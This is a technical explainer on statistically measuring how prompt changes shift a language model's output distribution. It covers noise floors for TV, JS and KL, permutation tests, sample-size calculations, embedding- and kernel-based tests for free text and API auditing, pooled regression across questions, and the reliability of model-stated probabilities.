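When both answers are equally likely, this equals $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, which is 0.13 for 20 responses per batch and 0.056 for 100. With $K$ equally likely labels, it becomes $\sqrt{(K-1)/(\pi n)}$.

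For JS, we can start from the approximation for small changes, in which KL is half the sum of each squared difference divided by the label's probability. A label with probability $p$ has an average squared difference of $2p(1-p)/n$, so it adds $(1-p)/n$ to KL. Over $K$ labels, these terms add up to $(K-1)/n$. JS is about a quarter of KL, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JS}] \approx \frac{K-1}{4n}$$

For equally likely labels, the formulas give these noise floors:

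| Responses per batch | TV, two labels | TV, four labels | JS, two labels | JS, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |

The noise floor for TV depends on how certain the model is. With two possible answers and 100 responses per batch, it is 0.056 when the answers are equally likely and 0.025 when one has a probability of 95%. Comparing raw TV across questions will therefore tend to show more sensitivity where the model is less certain, even if the perturbations have no effect. The noise floor for JS doesn't depend on the probabilities, as long as each answer appears at least a few times.

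With one response per prompt, we can only measure whether the two responses differ. If a question has two equally likely answers, the responses differ half the time even when changing the input has no effect. Adding more such questions makes the estimate of that 50% more precise but doesn't lower it. More questions don't lower the mean total variation (TV) distance either. With 20 responses per batch, it would be about 0.13 over 1,000 such questions, even though the true distance is zero. Reducing this noise floor requires more responses per question.

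Taking the most common answer in each batch can still leave a lot of sampling noise. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a researcher compares the majority answers in two batches of 21. The majority answers will differ 29% of the time, even though the model's most probable answer never changes.

Subtracting the noise floor from the measured TV overcorrects when there is a real effect. If a perturbation moves the probability of one answer to a two-answer question from 45% to 55%, the true TV is 0.10, and the measured TV with 100 responses per prompt averages about 0.105. Subtracting the noise floor of 0.056 would cut the estimate to about half the true value. Noise inflates TV mainly when the true change is near zero, because taking the absolute value then turns negative errors into positive ones.

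Squared differences are easier to correct, because the average squared difference is the squared true difference plus the variance of the noise. In the two-answer case, an estimate of the squared change that is right on average is

$$(\hat p-\hat q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n-1}$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the shares of the first answer in the two batches. The result is sometimes negative, and researchers have to keep the negative values when they average over questions. Replacing them with zero would bring back the bias. JS behaves roughly like a squared difference for small changes, so subtracting $(K-1)/(4n)$ from it works fairly well.

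### KL and answers that never appear

KL is unsuitable for raw counts because it is infinite if an answer appears in the batch used as its first argument but not in the other. This can easily happen by chance when an answer is rare, even if both batches come from the same prompt. If an answer has a probability of 1%, a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of not containing it. With two such batches, there is a 23% chance that the answer appears in the first but not in the second.

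Smoothing makes it finite, and we can calculate how much the result then depends on the added constant. Suppose an answer appears $c$ times in the first batch and never in the second, and the researcher adds a small constant $\alpha$ to every count. That answer contributes roughly

$$\frac{c}{n}\ln\frac{c}{\alpha}$$

to KL. For an answer that appears five times in 100 responses, each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds 0.12 nats. Going from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=0.001$ adds about 0.35 nats, while the noise floor for KL with two common labels is only 0.01. TV and JS, which need no smoothing, are safer defaults for counts.

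### Identical requests at temperature zero

The same request can produce different probabilities even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding involves no random draws. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and found that the log-probs fluctuated around an average. A provider's server processes several users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware.

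These fluctuations matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Models often store their logits with limited precision, so the top two can have exactly the same value. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.2% of greedy steps, and at up to 6.2% for some combinations of model and text. Since one changed token can alter everything after it, a researcher who compares greedy responses should send the original prompt at least twice and report how often the responses to it differ.

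Some models don't allow greedy decoding. OpenAI's guide says to remove the temperature setting as well when reasoning is on, so users of GPT-6 Astra have to accept OpenAI's sampling setting.

The model behind an API can also change during a study. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, though they couldn't confirm them with the providers. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved models with public weights. If a researcher runs all the original prompts in one month and all the changed prompts in the next, an unannounced update would look like an effect of changing the prompts. Alternating between original and changed prompts prevents this.

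### A permutation test on labels

The formulas for the noise floor assume large batches and known probabilities. A permutation test needs neither, and works with any distance. The researcher follows these steps:

1. Draw $n$ responses to each prompt, label them, and compute the distance between the two batches.
2. Put all $2n$ labels together, shuffle them, and split them into two new batches of $n$.
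3. Compute the distance between the new batches, and repeat the shuffle $B$ times.
4. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by $B+1$.

The resulting p-value is the probability that a distance at least this large would occur if the perturbation had no effect. Shuffling works because, without an effect, it makes no difference which prompt a response came from. The average distance over the shuffles also estimates the noise floor.

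Suppose a model chooses A in 12 of 20 responses to one prompt and in 6 of 20 responses to another. TV is 0.30, but randomly shuffling the responses between the two prompts gives a difference at least this large 11% of the time. In the nursing question, the model went from choosing A in 26 of 100 responses to choosing it in 70 of 100, and shuffling would almost never produce a difference that large.

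For a two-answer question with batches of equal size, TV and JS give the same p-value. The total number of A's is the same in every shuffle, so both distances rank the shuffles by how unevenly the A's are split between the batches. With more than two possible answers, the two distances can disagree about which shuffles are more extreme. To test a perturbation over many questions, the researcher compares the mean distance across questions, shuffling the batch labels only within each question because answers to different questions aren't interchangeable.

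### How many responses does it take to detect a TV of 0.1?

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the change with a significance threshold of 5%. For a two-answer question that moves from probability $p$ to $q$, the required number of responses to each prompt is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}{(p-q)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a change from 45% to 55% takes about 390 responses to each prompt. A change from 95% to 85% takes about 140, because the answers vary less. Detecting a TV half as large takes about four times as many responses, so a change from 47.5% to 52.5% needs nearly 1,600.

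With more than two labels, the number of responses needed also depends on how the probability moves between them. On a question with four equally likely options, a standard chi-squared test needs about 260 responses per prompt to detect a shift of 0.1 from one option to another. It needs about 540 if two options each lose 0.05 and the other two each gain 0.05, although TV is 0.1 in both cases.

Testing many perturbations requires even more responses, since 20 tests at a threshold of 5% will produce one false alarm on average. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of perturbations. With 20 perturbations, detecting a change from 45% to 55% then takes about 740 responses instead of 390.

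A study that only needs the average effect can spread its responses over many questions. Suppose a perturbation changes the probability of a given answer by 0.1 on each of about 120 two-answer questions, raising it on some and lowering it on others. Roughly 20 responses to each version of each question, or 4,800 in total, are enough to detect the average squared change, but not to give a reliable result for any single question. If all the changes are in the same direction, the researcher can average the signed changes instead and needs far fewer responses.

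### Testing free-text responses

Labels are unavailable when the output is an essay or medical advice, where nearly every response is worded differently. Rauba and colleagues designed a test for such cases that needs only sampled text. They draw one batch of responses to the original prompt and another to the changed prompt, and convert each response to an embedding. They compute the cosine similarity for every pair of responses within the original batch, and for every pair with one response from each batch. With 20 responses per prompt, this gives 190 similarities within the original batch and 400 between the batches.

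The effect size is the JS between these two sets of similarities. If the perturbation has no effect, a response to the perturbed input should be about as similar to an original response as two original responses are to each other. Rauba and colleagues get a p-value by shuffling the responses between the two batches and recomputing all the similarities.

They shuffle the responses because the similarities aren't independent. One unusual response lowers every similarity that involves it, so shuffling the similarities would count that response as many separate pieces of evidence. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), assumed that the similarities themselves were interchangeable.

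In their main experiment, they asked nine models a healthcare question and added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the responses to stay much the same for four medical roles and to change for four others: a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for a machine learning conference. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Medical roles with a significant change | Other roles with a significant change |
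|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the large models behaved as expected and the smaller ones didn't, but Llama 3.1 8B matched their expectations as well as GPT-3.5 did. It's also unclear that a medical role should have no effect. A nurse and a doctor might reasonably answer a patient differently, so a significant change for Gemma isn't necessarily a fault.

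The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. GPT-4's effect of 0.27 for "child" was not significant, but Gemma's smaller effect of 0.24 for "nurse" was. Many non-significant effects were around 0.2, so a JS of that size can easily be noise. JS also depends on how the researcher bins the similarities, because it would reach its maximum if every similarity were treated as a distinct outcome.

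The same test can measure whether a model reacts to the right things. Rauba and colleagues changed details in patient records that should affect advice on heart disease, such as cholesterol, and details that shouldn't, such as the patient's name. They compared how often the test detected each kind of change. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of the irrelevant changes, the test detected more of the relevant changes with Phi-3 than with any other model. When they allowed 5%, it detected the most with Mistral 7B.

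Rauba and colleagues found that replacing JS with other distances changed the effect sizes but mostly left the same results significant. The choice of embedding mattered more because it generally affected both effect sizes and p-values. They also found that changes were harder to detect when the prompt was longer.

### What the similarity scores miss

The test can only detect differences that change the similarity scores. If "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" have nearly the same embedding, a perturbation that changes the dose will barely change the scores. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the output distributions are identical, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge.

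Even with a perfect embedding, the test can miss a change because it never compares the changed responses with one another. Suppose half the original responses recommend surgery and half recommend radiation, and after a perturbation every response recommends surgery. Similarity is 1 when two responses make the same recommendation and 0 when they differ. Two original responses agree half the time, and so do an original response and a changed one. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, and the test detects no change even though TV is 0.50. Running the test again with the two prompts swapped would reveal the change, since two changed responses always agree.

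### Kernel tests from API auditing

MMD avoids this gap because its estimate uses similarities within each batch as well as between the two. In the surgery example, the average similarity is 0.5 within the original batch, 1 within the changed batch and 0.5 between the two, so the squared MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the researcher leaves out each response's similarity to itself, the estimate of the squared MMD also averages zero when nothing has changed. The researcher can get a p-value by shuffling responses between the batches, as before.

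Auditors use such tests to check whether an API is serving the advertised model. Irena Gao and colleagues developed a version based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two responses have different tokens. It needs no embedding model, but it is sensitive to small changes in wording. An extra word at the start of one response shifts every later token, so two nearly identical texts can look completely different. An embedding kernel is probably better for changed prompts, because a perturbation often alters the opening words of the response.

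Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others on 290 altered copies of five open models. They changed the weights and kept the prompts the same, so their results show how sensitive the tests are to small changes in a model, not how the tests perform on reworded prompts. AUROC here is the probability that an altered copy gets a higher test score than an unaltered one.

| Test | Data used | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
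|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with Hamming distance | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | multiple-choice answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Average log-probs | one output token for one prompt | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The third test, Chauvin and colleagues' own, requests the log-probs of the first output token several times, averages them for each token, and compares the averages with a permutation test. All three tests used only ten samples per prompt, so the MMD test might do better with more. The comparison still shows how much information is lost without log-probs. When Chauvin and colleagues removed a fraction of the models' weights, the log-prob test reliably detected the change when about one weight in 1,000 was removed, while the MMD test did so only when half were removed.

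### Pooling information across questions

Researchers can also learn more from a small sample by assuming that related questions have something in common. Matton and colleagues did this by fitting one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset.

A multinomial logistic regression describes how changing a concept, such as an applicant's gender, shifts the log-odds of each answer. Another language model first assigned the concepts to broader categories. The regression assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar magnitude but can push in different directions. If changing gender usually has small effects on other questions, the regression attributes more of an apparently large effect on a further question to noise than it would if large effects were common.

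As a simplified example, take a two-answer question near 50/50, with 50 responses to each version. The estimated shift in log-odds has a standard error of 0.4. If true shifts in that category are centered on zero and also have a standard deviation of 0.4, the best estimate is half the measured shift, so a measured shift of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.4. With 500 responses to each version, the standard error falls to about 0.13 and the estimate rises to 0.73.

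Logistic regression never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, so KL stays finite without a smoothing constant. But for rare answers, the assumptions about similar effects largely determine the estimate, much as a smoothing constant would. Pooling also understates a real effect that is unusual for its category. If gender affects one question out of 30, the other 29 will pull down the estimate for that question. An auditor looking for isolated failures should therefore collect more responses to the suspicious questions instead of relying on the pooled estimate.

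### Asking the model to state its probabilities

Asking the model how likely it would be to give each answer takes only one request per prompt, but there are reasons to doubt that the stated probabilities match how often the model gives each answer.

Xiao and colleagues studied a related gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 zeros and ones generated by a program and asked whether each set came from a stated distribution. The model was good at rejecting wrong distributions. They then asked it to produce zeros and ones itself with a stated probability, making 100 separate requests for each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1.

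The average TV between the requested and actual probabilities was 0.25 when the prompt stated only the probability of a one. It fell to 0.12 or 0.16 when the prompt stated both probabilities, depending on which came first. A perfect sampler would have scored about 0.03 because the number of requests was limited. The best wording differed among the four models tested, and longer reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help.

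This evidence is indirect, because Xiao and colleagues gave the model the probabilities instead of asking it to predict its own behavior. Still, it shows that a model can reason well about probabilities and not follow them when it answers. The nursing question is another reason for caution, because a model whose explanations leave out the influence of gender might also state the same probabilities for both versions of the question.

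Stated probabilities could still be useful for measuring sensitivity if their errors are the same for both prompts. On a two-answer question, a model that always overstates the probability of A by 0.1 would give the right TV because the error cancels when one probability is subtracted from the other. A researcher can check this by sampling responses to both versions of some questions and comparing the stated change with the sampled one. With 100 responses per version and probabilities near 50%, the sampled change will differ from the true change by about 0.06 on average, so a disagreement of that size is not evidence against the stated probabilities.
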